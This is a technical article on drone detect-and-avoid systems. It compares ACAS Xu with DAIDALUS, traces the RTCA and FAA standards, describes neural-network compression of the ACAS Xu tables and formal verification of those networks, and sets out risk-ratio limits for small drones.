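In the summer of 2017, a test team flew 250 scripted encounters between a large drone and a small crewed aircraft over Edwards Air Force Base. The drone carried a development version of ACAS Xu. Davies and Wu later ran DAIDALUS on the recorded data from seven of these encounters, which gave NASA an early chance to compare the two systems on the same flights.

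The two systems' well clear alerts were similar, though ACAS Xu's came 3 seconds earlier on average. ACAS Xu also showed the pilot a wider range of headings to avoid. Its collision avoidance alerts came 10 to 15 seconds later than DAIDALUS's warnings, as Davies and Wu expected, because they are meant to prevent an NMAC rather than a loss of well clear, which covers a much larger volume.

Both systems also had faults. In several encounters, ACAS Xu's bands covered every heading before it issued any advisory. In one of them, the pilot had no recommended manoeuvre for about 15 seconds. DO-365 requires a system to offer some avoidance manoeuvre at all times, except during an NMAC.

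In another encounter, the drone was flying east towards an intruder that would pass 0.6 nautical miles to the north. ACAS Xu advised a turn to the north, into headings that its own bands marked as ones to avoid. It strengthened the turn from 20 to 42 degrees and then, 42 seconds after the first advice, reversed to 48 degrees south. DAIDALUS suggested south throughout. Davies and Wu suggest that ACAS Xu scored both directions nearly equally at first, then kept strengthening the turn because a reversal would have scored worse. If so, the penalty on reversals, which makes guidance steadier in most encounters, kept the system on a poor first choice.

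DAIDALUS's alerts flickered in all six encounters designed to test the well clear functions. The drone was 300 feet above the intruder, inside the 450-foot threshold, but the ADS-B data was noisy and DAIDALUS projected the errors forward. If the intruder appears to descend at 150 feet per minute when it is actually level, the predicted separation after one minute is 450 feet, and the alert disappears until the next measurement shows level flight. The formal result about matching distances does not cover this case because the flickering came from measurement errors. ACAS Xu uses a range of possible states in its calculations, and its guidance stayed steady.

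Seven encounters with an unfinished version cannot show which system is better. The pilot followed ACAS Xu's guidance in six of them and the drone flew straight on in the seventh, so nobody saw what would have happened if the drone had followed DAIDALUS's guidance. The comparison is most useful for identifying faults, because each system had a problem that showed up within a few flights and that the other avoided.

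### Phantom intruders

NASA later gave DAIDALUS a way to deal with sensor noise. The tracking software estimates the error in its measurements, and DAIDALUS uses these estimates to create "phantom" intruders with slightly different positions and velocities from the measured one. It then combines the alerts and bands for all of them. In the flickering encounters, at least one phantom would probably have stayed within 450 feet of the drone's altitude and kept the alert on.

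The designer has to choose how many standard deviations of error the phantoms should cover. In *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Abramson, Refai and colleagues tested various values in more than 80,000 simulated encounters between slow drones and non-cooperative aircraft, using a noisy radar with a range of 3 nautical miles. They scored the severity of each loss of well clear from 0% (no loss) to 100% (a collision), and compared the average score with the average when the drone did not react.

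With no protection against noise, the average severity was 16.2% of that baseline, more than twice the figure for perfect sensors. Enlarging only the horizontal threshold, from 2,200 to 3,342 feet, cut it to 8.0%. Also using a vertical threshold of 4,000 feet cut it to 6.5%. The best phantom settings did about equally well.

More conservative phantom settings also increased the pilot's workload. At the most conservative settings, simulated pilots made more than twice as many decisions as with no protection. When the horizontal setting exceeded three standard deviations, the bands filled up so early that recovery guidance appeared more than 20 seconds before the loss of well clear, which the researchers considered too soon.

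To choose a setting, Abramson and colleagues combined severity, workload and early recovery guidance into one score. They weighted severity ten times as heavily as each of the other two, and acknowledged that any such choice is subjective. The best setting, two standard deviations horizontally, stayed the best over a wide range of weights. It also performed well in nearly 200,000 encounters from another model. The phantoms scored only slightly better than the fixed buffers in this test, but their advantage might be larger with sensors whose accuracy varies more.

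### Requirements or an algorithm

DO-386 prescribes an algorithm, as the standards for TCAS and ACAS Xa do, while DO-365 sets requirements that any design may meet.

A manufacturer can replace the way DAIDALUS handles noise with a better method and still comply, provided the alerts come on time and the guidance meets the rules. But a compliant system may not be safe. Riedel points out that the volumes and alert times do not guarantee the required risk ratio, because the logic, the sensors and the pilot's display all affect it. Two systems could pass the same tests and still perform quite differently in traffic, so each new design needs its own large set of simulations.

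When a standard prescribes the algorithm, the committee can do most of that work once, because simulations of the standard's software apply to all faithful copies, at least if their sensors and pilots resemble the simulated ones. Those copies also share the algorithm's faults, and a manufacturer cannot fix one, such as ACAS Xu's livelock, without departing from the standard.

In practice the styles overlap. DO-386 takes its well clear definition from DO-365, and RTCA treats ACAS Xu as one implementation of the general standard, although ACAS Xu issues no red well clear warnings. The committee made an exception after finding that yellow alerts followed by resolution advisories were enough to meet the safety objectives. It could drop the red warning only because it also had a way to measure the safety that the warning was meant to provide.

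The current edition, DO-365C, dates from September 2022, and a revision called Change 1 followed in March 2025. DO-365C covers drones in most controlled and uncontrolled airspace between 400 feet above the ground and about 18,000 feet. Riedel notes that it specifies only the function of remaining well clear and leaves collision avoidance to a separate system.

### From a volume to a radar

A related standard, DO-366, covers the radar that finds non-cooperative aircraft. The radar's required range depends largely on the well clear volume, because the radar must detect an intruder early enough for the system to raise an alert, the pilot to respond and the drone to turn away before the intruder reaches the volume's boundary.

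The FAA's draft order for this equipment, *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), sorts radars by the drone's speed and agility. The delay in the table is the time between the radar detecting the intruder and the drone starting its manoeuvre.

| Radar class | Drone's speed | Well clear volume | Delay | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100–291 knots | non-cooperative | 25 s | 1.5° per second |
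| A2 | 40–200 knots | non-cooperative | 25 s | 3° per second |
| A3 | 40–110 knots | non-cooperative | 25 s | 7° per second |
| B1 | 40–200 knots | en-route | 25 s | 3° per second |
| B2 | set for each aircraft | non-cooperative | normally 10 s | set for each aircraft |

Class A3 is for drones that cannot carry a heavy radar, and both B classes support ACAS Xu's collision avoidance. Class B2, added in the March 2025 edition, DO-366B, allows a shorter radar range if the manufacturer can justify a shorter response delay. If a drone at 110 knots meets an aircraft at 170 knots head-on, they close by 1.9 nautical miles in 25 seconds but only 0.8 nautical miles in 10, so cutting the delay from 25 seconds to 10 reduces the range the radar needs by more than a mile.

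Class A1 applies the non-cooperative volume to drones flying at up to 291 knots. That is nearly three times the top speed in Serres's simulations, so justifying the disc at those speeds requires other evidence.

The draft classes a radar failure as minor if the radar stops working and the crew knows about it. The failure is major if the radar stops working without any indication or produces false data. Major is one level below the FAA's classification of a missing resolution advisory in an airliner.

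### The orders of February 2026

TSO-C211a took effect on 26 February 2026. It adopted both DO-365C and DO-386, so a manufacturer can seek approval under one order for either its own design or ACAS Xu. The final radar order, TSO-C212a, took effect the same day, and the FAA listed DO-366B under it.

Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* quotes Robert Rose, head of the US company Reliable Robotics, who said the new orders added an equipment class for terminal areas, radar support for ACAS Xu, and requirements for busy urban airspace below 5,000 feet. The article gives 24 August 2027 as the new orders' expiry date, but this is more likely to be the last day for applications under the old ones. The draft radar order allowed applications under its predecessor for another 18 months, a period that ends at about that time.

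Rose welcomed the orders as a framework for certifying his company's system, which suggests that it was not yet approved. Neither the article nor the FAA's progress reports name a product authorised under either order. The progress reports track documents rather than equipment, so such a product may still exist.

Manufacturers also lack some of the guidance they need for the next step, installation approval. In March 2026, the FAA expected to finish an advisory circular on DAA by June 2027. By June 2026, it had moved that date to June 2028 and was also planning another revision of the main order, TSO-C211b, to cover the next edition of the DAA standard, DO-365D, and the helicopter system ACAS Xr.

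## Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu table, and what was proved about them

ACAS Xu stores its logic tables on the drone, and an early version was too large for the available computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers shrank it by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping states where the costs changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five costs each, or 2.4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per cost. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted to use existing equipment, and they judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

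From 2016, researchers at Stanford University and Lincoln Laboratory trained neural networks to replace the table. The networks later became a popular test case for researchers trying to prove properties of neural networks. They are research prototypes based on an early horizontal table. DO-386, the published standard, still uses tables and also covers vertical advisories, so a proof about the prototypes does not directly apply to a certified ACAS Xu.

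### Training networks to imitate the table

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. This one had seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder (ρ);
- the intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose (θ);
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ);
- the speeds of the two aircraft;
- the time until they lose vertical separation (τ);
- the previous advisory.

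Its five outputs were the costs of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn required), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest cost, though in some of the papers the sign is reversed and it selects the highest. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs come close to the table's entries. The network had about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

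Small errors in the costs can still change the advisory. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a cost of 10.0 and a strong left turn 10.2. A network that outputs 10.15 and 10.05 is off by only 0.15 on each, but it selects the strong turn instead of the weak one. When the team trained a network to minimise ordinary squared error, it matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily if they raised the cost of the best advisory or lowered the cost of another, and the match rose to 90–94%. Over all states, including the many where no turn is needed, the network's advisory differed from the table's 2% of the time. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative, differed more than 6% of the time even at 100 megabytes.

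A single large network was too slow, taking 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders nearby, the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second. So Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for each state, and it takes only the other five inputs. The networks described in the 2018 paper have six layers of 45 units (270 in total), while those that most later researchers analysed have six layers of 50 (300 in total). Either set of 45 networks fits in less than 3 megabytes.

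The first set of small networks was less safe than the table across 10 million simulated encounters, so the team had to find the cause.

| Logic | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the costs | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 1.45 | 3.1% |

One cause was a penalty in the table for declaring "clear of conflict" while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty switched on abruptly at the edge of a region. Because a network is a continuous function, it fits such a jump badly and becomes less accurate elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output afterwards.

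The other cause was the lopsided error measure. It had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest so much that the online costs, which ACAS X adds in flight, could no longer change which advisory was chosen. The team solved this by training the networks on the advisories that the table would select with the online costs included.

The final networks had a slightly lower NMAC rate than the table, but the difference is about 21 NMACs out of nearly 1,500, which could be due to chance. A network could in principle outperform the table, because the table rounds each state to the nearest entry, whereas a network's output varies smoothly between entries. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and prevented an NMAC.

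### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Simulating ten million encounters can't show what a network does on inputs nobody simulated. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can check some properties of a network for all the inputs in a range at once.

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds them up, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is known which of these two cases applies to each unit, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The simplex algorithm, a standard method, can then either find an input that satisfies a set of linear conditions or establish that none exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

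Reluplex avoids trying most of them. To prove a property, it searches the stated range for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false, and the engineers have a specific case to examine. If it establishes that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range.

A network with two hidden units shows how the search works. Let the input be *x*, the units *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *a* + *b*. Suppose we ask whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can make *y* at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with everything at zero and raises *y* to 0.5, which pushes *a* up to 0.5. The input to *a* is still 0, so the unit is now inconsistent. Reluplex allows this temporarily, then repairs it by raising *x* to 0.5. Now *b* receives −0.5 and stays at zero, so all the equations hold and Reluplex has found an answer, *x* = 0.5, without guessing the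 switch position of either unit.

Now ask whether an *x* between −1 and 1 can make *y* at least 1.5. Taken separately, *a* and *b* can each reach 1, so their limits don't rule it out, and repairing one unit keeps breaking the other. After a set number of repairs to the same unit (five, in the experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into two cases:

- If *a* is on, *x* is at least 0, so *b* is off and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
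- If *a* is off, *x* is at most 0, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Both cases contradict the requirement, so no such input exists. Setting one switch also determined the state of the other. Likewise, in the larger ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the states of all the rest.

Verifying such properties is NP-complete, so Reluplex may take impractically long in the worst case. But it was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

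The results are not quite mathematical proofs, because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program monitored and corrected the accumulated error, but Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers.

### Ten properties

The team wrote ten properties for the networks and tested each on the networks it applied to.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
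|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 h |
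| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | time ran out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 h |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 h |
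| 10 | Distant intruder, previous advisory strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 h |

The times for property 1 cover only the 41 networks that gave an answer.

In full, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, property 3 is:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, ownship speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960,
then cost(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four costs.

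Property 8 concerns an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200,
then the lowest cost is that of "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input at which the network's output was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the team decided that the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can briefly have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The team considered this acceptable.

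The researchers also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. Of five arbitrary inputs to one network, three were stable under every size of change they tried, and the other two were stable only under smaller changes. Each of these results applies only to inputs close to the one tested, and the team could prove the equivalent for all inputs only on small networks.

### What the properties leave open

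The ten properties describe what the designers expected to see on a map of the advisories: no needless turns, no stray patches of one advisory inside another, and no strong turns when the aircraft are well separated in altitude. None comes from a risk limit or a safety requirement in a standard. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) object that the properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and would not be enough to certify a system.

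Property 3 shows how little such a statement can require. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet apart and the same altitude they are less than a second from colliding. A network could advise no turn until then, when a turn would be too late to help, and still satisfy the property. The property also covers only about one part in 40 million of the network's possible inputs, calculated by multiplying the fractions it covers of the five input ranges. Property 7 was the only one to cover every input to a network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

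Larger ranges and earlier alerts would improve the properties, but each property would still concern a single output, and a flight depends on a sequence of them. "Turn left" and "turn right" may both be reasonable when an intruder is dead ahead, but a drone that alternates between them will keep flying towards it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties like the ten above "sanity checks" because they do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time.

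### Following every possible flight

To get that kind of guarantee, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS issues advisories for the ownship to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories for it to turn.

Their method divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every advisory that the network could give there. The method then uses the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. Starting from all the states in which an encounter can begin, it repeats this step until the reachable cells include an NMAC or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, the aircraft are safe for all future time, provided they move as assumed.

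The method cautiously assumes that any advisory possible in a cell may occur at every point in it, so it considers some flights that could never happen. A successful proof is still reliable, but a failed attempt may only mean that the cells were too large.

The VerticalCAS proof assumed that the intruder flew level and the pilot responded at once. It took 5.5 hours of processor time and showed that the aircraft would be at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost. The researchers then let the pilot's acceleration vary by increasing amounts from its nominal value of about 12 feet per second squared. The guarantee held for a variation of 5 feet per second squared, with 101 feet of vertical separation left, but failed at 6.

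The proof also failed when a three-second pilot delay was added. If the intruder was slightly above, the network advised a descent, but the pilot might still be following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship then passed through the intruder's altitude, the network reversed its advice, and the cycle could repeat until an NMAC. A rule against a second reversal, like the one in ACAS Xa, restored the guarantee.

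HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, taking 227 hours of processor time with the ownship fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. With exact turns and an intruder flying straight, the proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation, but it failed if the turn rates varied even slightly. The researchers lowered the penalty for alerting, recalculated the table and retrained the networks, which then tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.

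They could not prove safety with position errors of 5% of the range, or in initial tests with both aircraft at the same speed. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it. Any yes-or-no guarantee has the same problem, since a single hostile manoeuvre, however unlikely, can defeat it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead models aircraft motion as random and calculates probabilistic guarantees.

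### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. If the networks could not prevent collisions under those conditions, they would be unlikely to do so with delays and noise.

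They worked backwards from the collision. They divided all possible NMACs into about 1.27 million groups and calculated, one second at a time, which earlier states could have led to each. If a chain of states goes back to a point where the intruder is beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, the NMAC can happen in a complete encounter. To keep the number of possibilities finite, they rounded each state to a grid before giving it to the network. They then replayed any collision they found on the original networks, without rounding, to check that it was real.

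The search found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer alerting range might fix that. In another, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path, so the system induced the NMAC. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship and its bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump was the cause.

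For comparison, random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude produced an average of 17 NMACs in 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million encounters produced about seven. Nearly all of the simulated collisions involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. In the same-altitude simulations, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

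Most collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried to prove that a fast one was safe. They succeeded for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with 32 minutes of computation, but found a collision at 964. The proven range is about 590 to 710 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs and checks for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger area in half a second, between checks.

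As with adaptive stress testing, these results do not give a collision rate for real traffic. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so some of the collisions may come from the table that the networks imitate. Still, the networks could steer a drone into a collision even with perfect sensors, although the same family of networks had matched the table's safety in millions of simulated encounters and satisfied most of the ten properties.

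A guarantee against collisions would also not ensure that the drone completes its flight. Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, point out that DAA standards specify how a drone avoids traffic but not how it returns to its route. They simulated four drones crossing the same airspace with DAIDALUS, NASA's reference software. In 1.6% of the runs, at least one drone was still manoeuvring after 1,000 seconds. Giving the drones a fixed order of priority eliminated these cases and halved the extra fuel used.

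### Retraining, and keeping part of the table

Retraining can remove a known fault, as the team planned for property 8. But the parameters in a network's early layers affect all of its outputs, so correcting the advisories in one region may change them in another, and proofs about the old network no longer apply. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead builds a chosen safety property into the network's structure, so the network satisfies it however it is trained. In a test on collision avoidance, this did not reduce the network's accuracy. The method still requires someone to write the right property.

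Damour and colleagues, from a group that included Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proposed keeping part of the table. They used the table as the specification, since regulators had already accepted it. They divided the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners and used verification programs to check whether the network could give an advisory anywhere in a box that the table would not give there. Where they could not rule this out, the system stores the table's entries for that box and uses them instead of the network.

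This replaces a handful of hand-picked properties with a complete one, agreement with the table everywhere. It was practical only because the researchers limited the problem to two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. Varying the speeds would have required about 37 million. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and that the stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes in the two best designs.

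Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built similar hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the code. They compared each network with the table at every entry and stored the entries where the two disagreed. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the entries for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. The complete HorizontalCAS hybrid took up 4.8 megabytes. The VerticalCAS hybrid took up 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the stored entries.

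The guarantee holds only at the table's entries, and in flight the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The earlier box method also covered the space between entries. The hybrids also take more memory than a plain list of advisories, which at one byte per state would need about 2 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and 36 for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with the 4 gigabytes that a full ACAS X table needs, but HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller problems, and the hybrids output only an advisory, without its cost. They estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 megabytes. They also caution that each part of the full ACAS Xu problem would have about 1.2 billion states, against 54,000 in their version, so their figures do not predict the size of a real system.

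A hybrid also reproduces any mistakes in the table. If the table would steer a drone into a collision with an intruder, a hybrid that matches it perfectly would too.

### Learning without a table

In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy by trial and error in simulated encounters, receiving rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. This could help with problems too large for dynamic programming, such as encounters between many aircraft. But because the network is not trained to imitate a table, engineers have no reference to compare it against and no stored answer to fall back on.

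The specification then consists of the rewards, the simulator and any limits the engineers set on the results. Earlier collision avoidance systems trained by deep reinforcement learning had performed worse than existing logic. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone and colleagues (2022) used an optimiser to adjust the reward settings and found that this could improve both safety and operational suitability. The ACAS Xa team did similar tuning by hand.

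Properties like the ten above can still apply to such a network. The closed-loop methods can also apply, because they need only the network and a model of how the aircraft move. But there is no table to check the network against, and agreement with a table is the most complete specification anyone has checked for these systems.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The 45 prototype networks are still used as a benchmark. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses them to test a way of verifying compressed networks incrementally instead of from scratch, which partly addresses the problem with retraining. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing and therefore relevant to drones that detect aircraft by camera. Boniol is writing a doctoral thesis on the 45 networks, *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*, at the French aerospace institute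 ISAE-SUPAERO.

Proofs have become much faster. The 2019 method needed 227 hours for smaller networks, while Bak and Tran's method proved the original networks safe at the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS in 61 seconds on a 128-processor server, or about two hours of processor time. Their method rounds the inputs, which makes a network behave like a large table that a computer can check entry by entry. It works for a network of any size or type, but only if there are few inputs. For methods that analyse the network itself, Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison on collision avoidance in which no tool could both settle every question and handle large problems.

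The proofs also cover only one intruder at a time. To handle several, ACAS Xu needs the score of every advisory, so a network has to reproduce those scores accurately and also pick the same best advisory. Julian and colleagues showed ten simulated aircraft avoiding one another with their networks, but only in one example. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues looked for a network version of DAA logic to speed up their four-drone simulations, but found none available that could properly handle more than one intruder.

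## Risk limits and a collision avoidance design for small drones

ACAS Xu is meant for large drones, and little of what RTCA specified for them suits a 30-pound delivery drone. The radar needed for the 2017 well clear definition weighed more than 50 pounds, while a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds in total. DO-365C, the general standard for large drones, applies at 400 feet above the ground and higher, and small drones mostly fly below that.

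Small drones are also slow. A drone flying at 40 knots straight out of an intruder's path needs about a minute to cover 4,000 feet, the horizontal distance in the large-drone definition. At 200 knots it would need 12 seconds. *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid* reports that many small drones climb at about 500 feet per minute. At that rate, climbing 450 feet, the vertical distance in the same definition, takes 54 seconds. Descending is often not an option, because a drone at 200 feet has trees and power lines beneath it.

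Small drones also meet different traffic near the ground, including helicopters, crop dusters and ultralights, many of which broadcast nothing. They rarely meet airliners, so they have little need for the wide margin that keeps large drones from setting off TCAS. The other pilot is unlikely to help avoid a collision, because a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit and usually has no transponder or ADS-B Out.

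### The smaller well clear volume

Small drones have their own well clear volume, which extends 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet above and below. The research panel that developed it had also worked on the definition for large drones, and presented the new one at a drone convention in 2017, according to *Safe separation defined*, an article from AOPA, the US association of private aircraft owners and pilots. Radar coverage is poor at the heights where small drones fly, so crop-dusting pilots supplied GPS logs of their flights to fill the gaps. The researchers then simulated millions of crossings between small drones and crewed aircraft and looked for a distance at which the risk was acceptable. They left the areas around airports for a later study.

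ASTM adopted the volume and gives two reasons for making it smaller than the one for large drones. Small drones and the aircraft they meet approach each other more slowly, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with a small drone is less likely to be an actual collision because the drone is small. The volume has no time threshold, which Riedel explains would add little when closing speeds are low.

It still leaves little time in some encounters. A drone at 40 knots and a light aeroplane at 110 knots, meeting head-on, are 2,000 feet apart about 8 seconds before they collide.

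Nobody had fully checked whether the distances achieve everything they are supposed to. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a project description from an FAA-funded group of universities, points out that the supporting simulations often involved drones that did not react. The project's tasks include testing the distances with an avoidance system running, and finding out whether remote pilots can work with these distances and whether other pilots accept drones passing that close.

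### ASTM's limits

ASTM's standard, F3442, dates from 2020. The 2023 edition covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly at less than 100 knots in airspace where they seldom meet crewed aircraft. That airspace is mostly below about 1,200 feet in uncontrolled and lightly controlled areas, and below 400 to 500 feet around busier airports. The standard assumes that controllers do not separate the drone from other traffic.

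F3442 allows any kind of sensor, on the drone or on the ground, and either a pilot or software may make the decisions. The complete system must meet two limits for each type of intruder.

| Intruder | NMAC risk ratio | Loss of well clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts ADS-B Out | at most 0.18 | at most 0.40 |
| Has only a transponder, or neither | at most 0.30 | at most 0.50 |

ASTM took the limits from work by an ICAO panel on remotely piloted aircraft. The 0.18 limit matches ICAO's target for airliner collision avoidance equipment when the intruder has none. The second limit is meant to prevent systems from always waiting until the last few seconds to avoid other aircraft. A drone that did this could have an excellent risk ratio and still fail the second limit.

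The standard contains few rules about behaviour. An alert must come before the aircraft lose well clear, but the designer chooses how long before. The system must not use an intruder's flight plan to decide on a warning, because the intruder could depart from the plan at any time. False alarms should make up less than 10% of the tracks encountered. ASTM describes this figure as engineering judgement and a rule of thumb.

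To show that a system meets the ratios, its developer simulates a statistically significant number of encounters that represent the airspace where the drone will fly. The aviation authority must agree that the encounters are representative, because the ratios depend on the mix of traffic.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone that uses a camera to detect silent aircraft is flying at 400 feet and 40 knots. A light aeroplane approaches head-on at the same height at 110 knots, so they close at about 253 feet per second. After detection, the system takes 5 seconds to confirm the track and begin a descent at 500 feet per minute, or 8.3 feet per second.

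To avoid an NMAC, the drone must be 100 feet lower by the time the aircraft are 500 feet apart. The descent takes 12 seconds, or 17 with the delay, so the camera must detect the aeroplane at 500 + 17 × 253 ≈ 4,800 feet. To stay well clear, the drone must be 250 feet lower by the time they are 2,000 feet apart. That takes 35 seconds including the delay, so the camera must detect the aeroplane at 2,000 + 35 × 253 ≈ 10,900 feet.

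Now suppose that the camera has found the aeroplane by 4,800 feet in 80% of such encounters, but by 10,900 feet in only 45%. If every detection in time leads to a successful descent and every late one to a failure, then

- risk ratio = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, which is within the limit of 0.30;
- loss of well clear ratio = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.50.

The system fails, although it would prevent four out of five NMACs. Either a better camera or a drone that descends twice as fast would fix this. The faster drone would lose 250 feet in 15 seconds instead of 30, which would reduce the required range to about 7,100 feet. If the camera has found the aeroplane by that range in 60% of encounters, the ratio is 0.40 and the system passes.

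A real assessment needs a simulation because it has to include turns, intruders that manoeuvre, and NMACs that the system itself causes. The example also assumes that the drone has room to descend. From 400 feet it ends up at 150, but from 200 feet it could not make the manoeuvre.

### Comparing the limits with human pilots

The ICAO panel did not derive its numbers from how well pilots avoid collisions by looking out of the window, but researchers have since tried to compare the two. When two crewed aircraft meet, either pilot may see the other aircraft and turn away. If each pilot independently fails to do so half the time, both fail in a quarter of encounters. A small drone gets no such help from the other pilot, so it would need a ratio of 0.25 on its own to match the pair.

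ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) measured how well pilots see other aircraft. Researchers at Mississippi State University recruited 137 pilots, fitted them with eye-tracking glasses and flew other aircraft near them. Less experienced pilots tended to search a much narrower range of angles outside the cockpit than experienced ones. The team used the results in thousands of simulated encounters and recommended that standards such as F3442 require drones to be at least as safe as two crewed aircraft whose pilots rely on sight alone.

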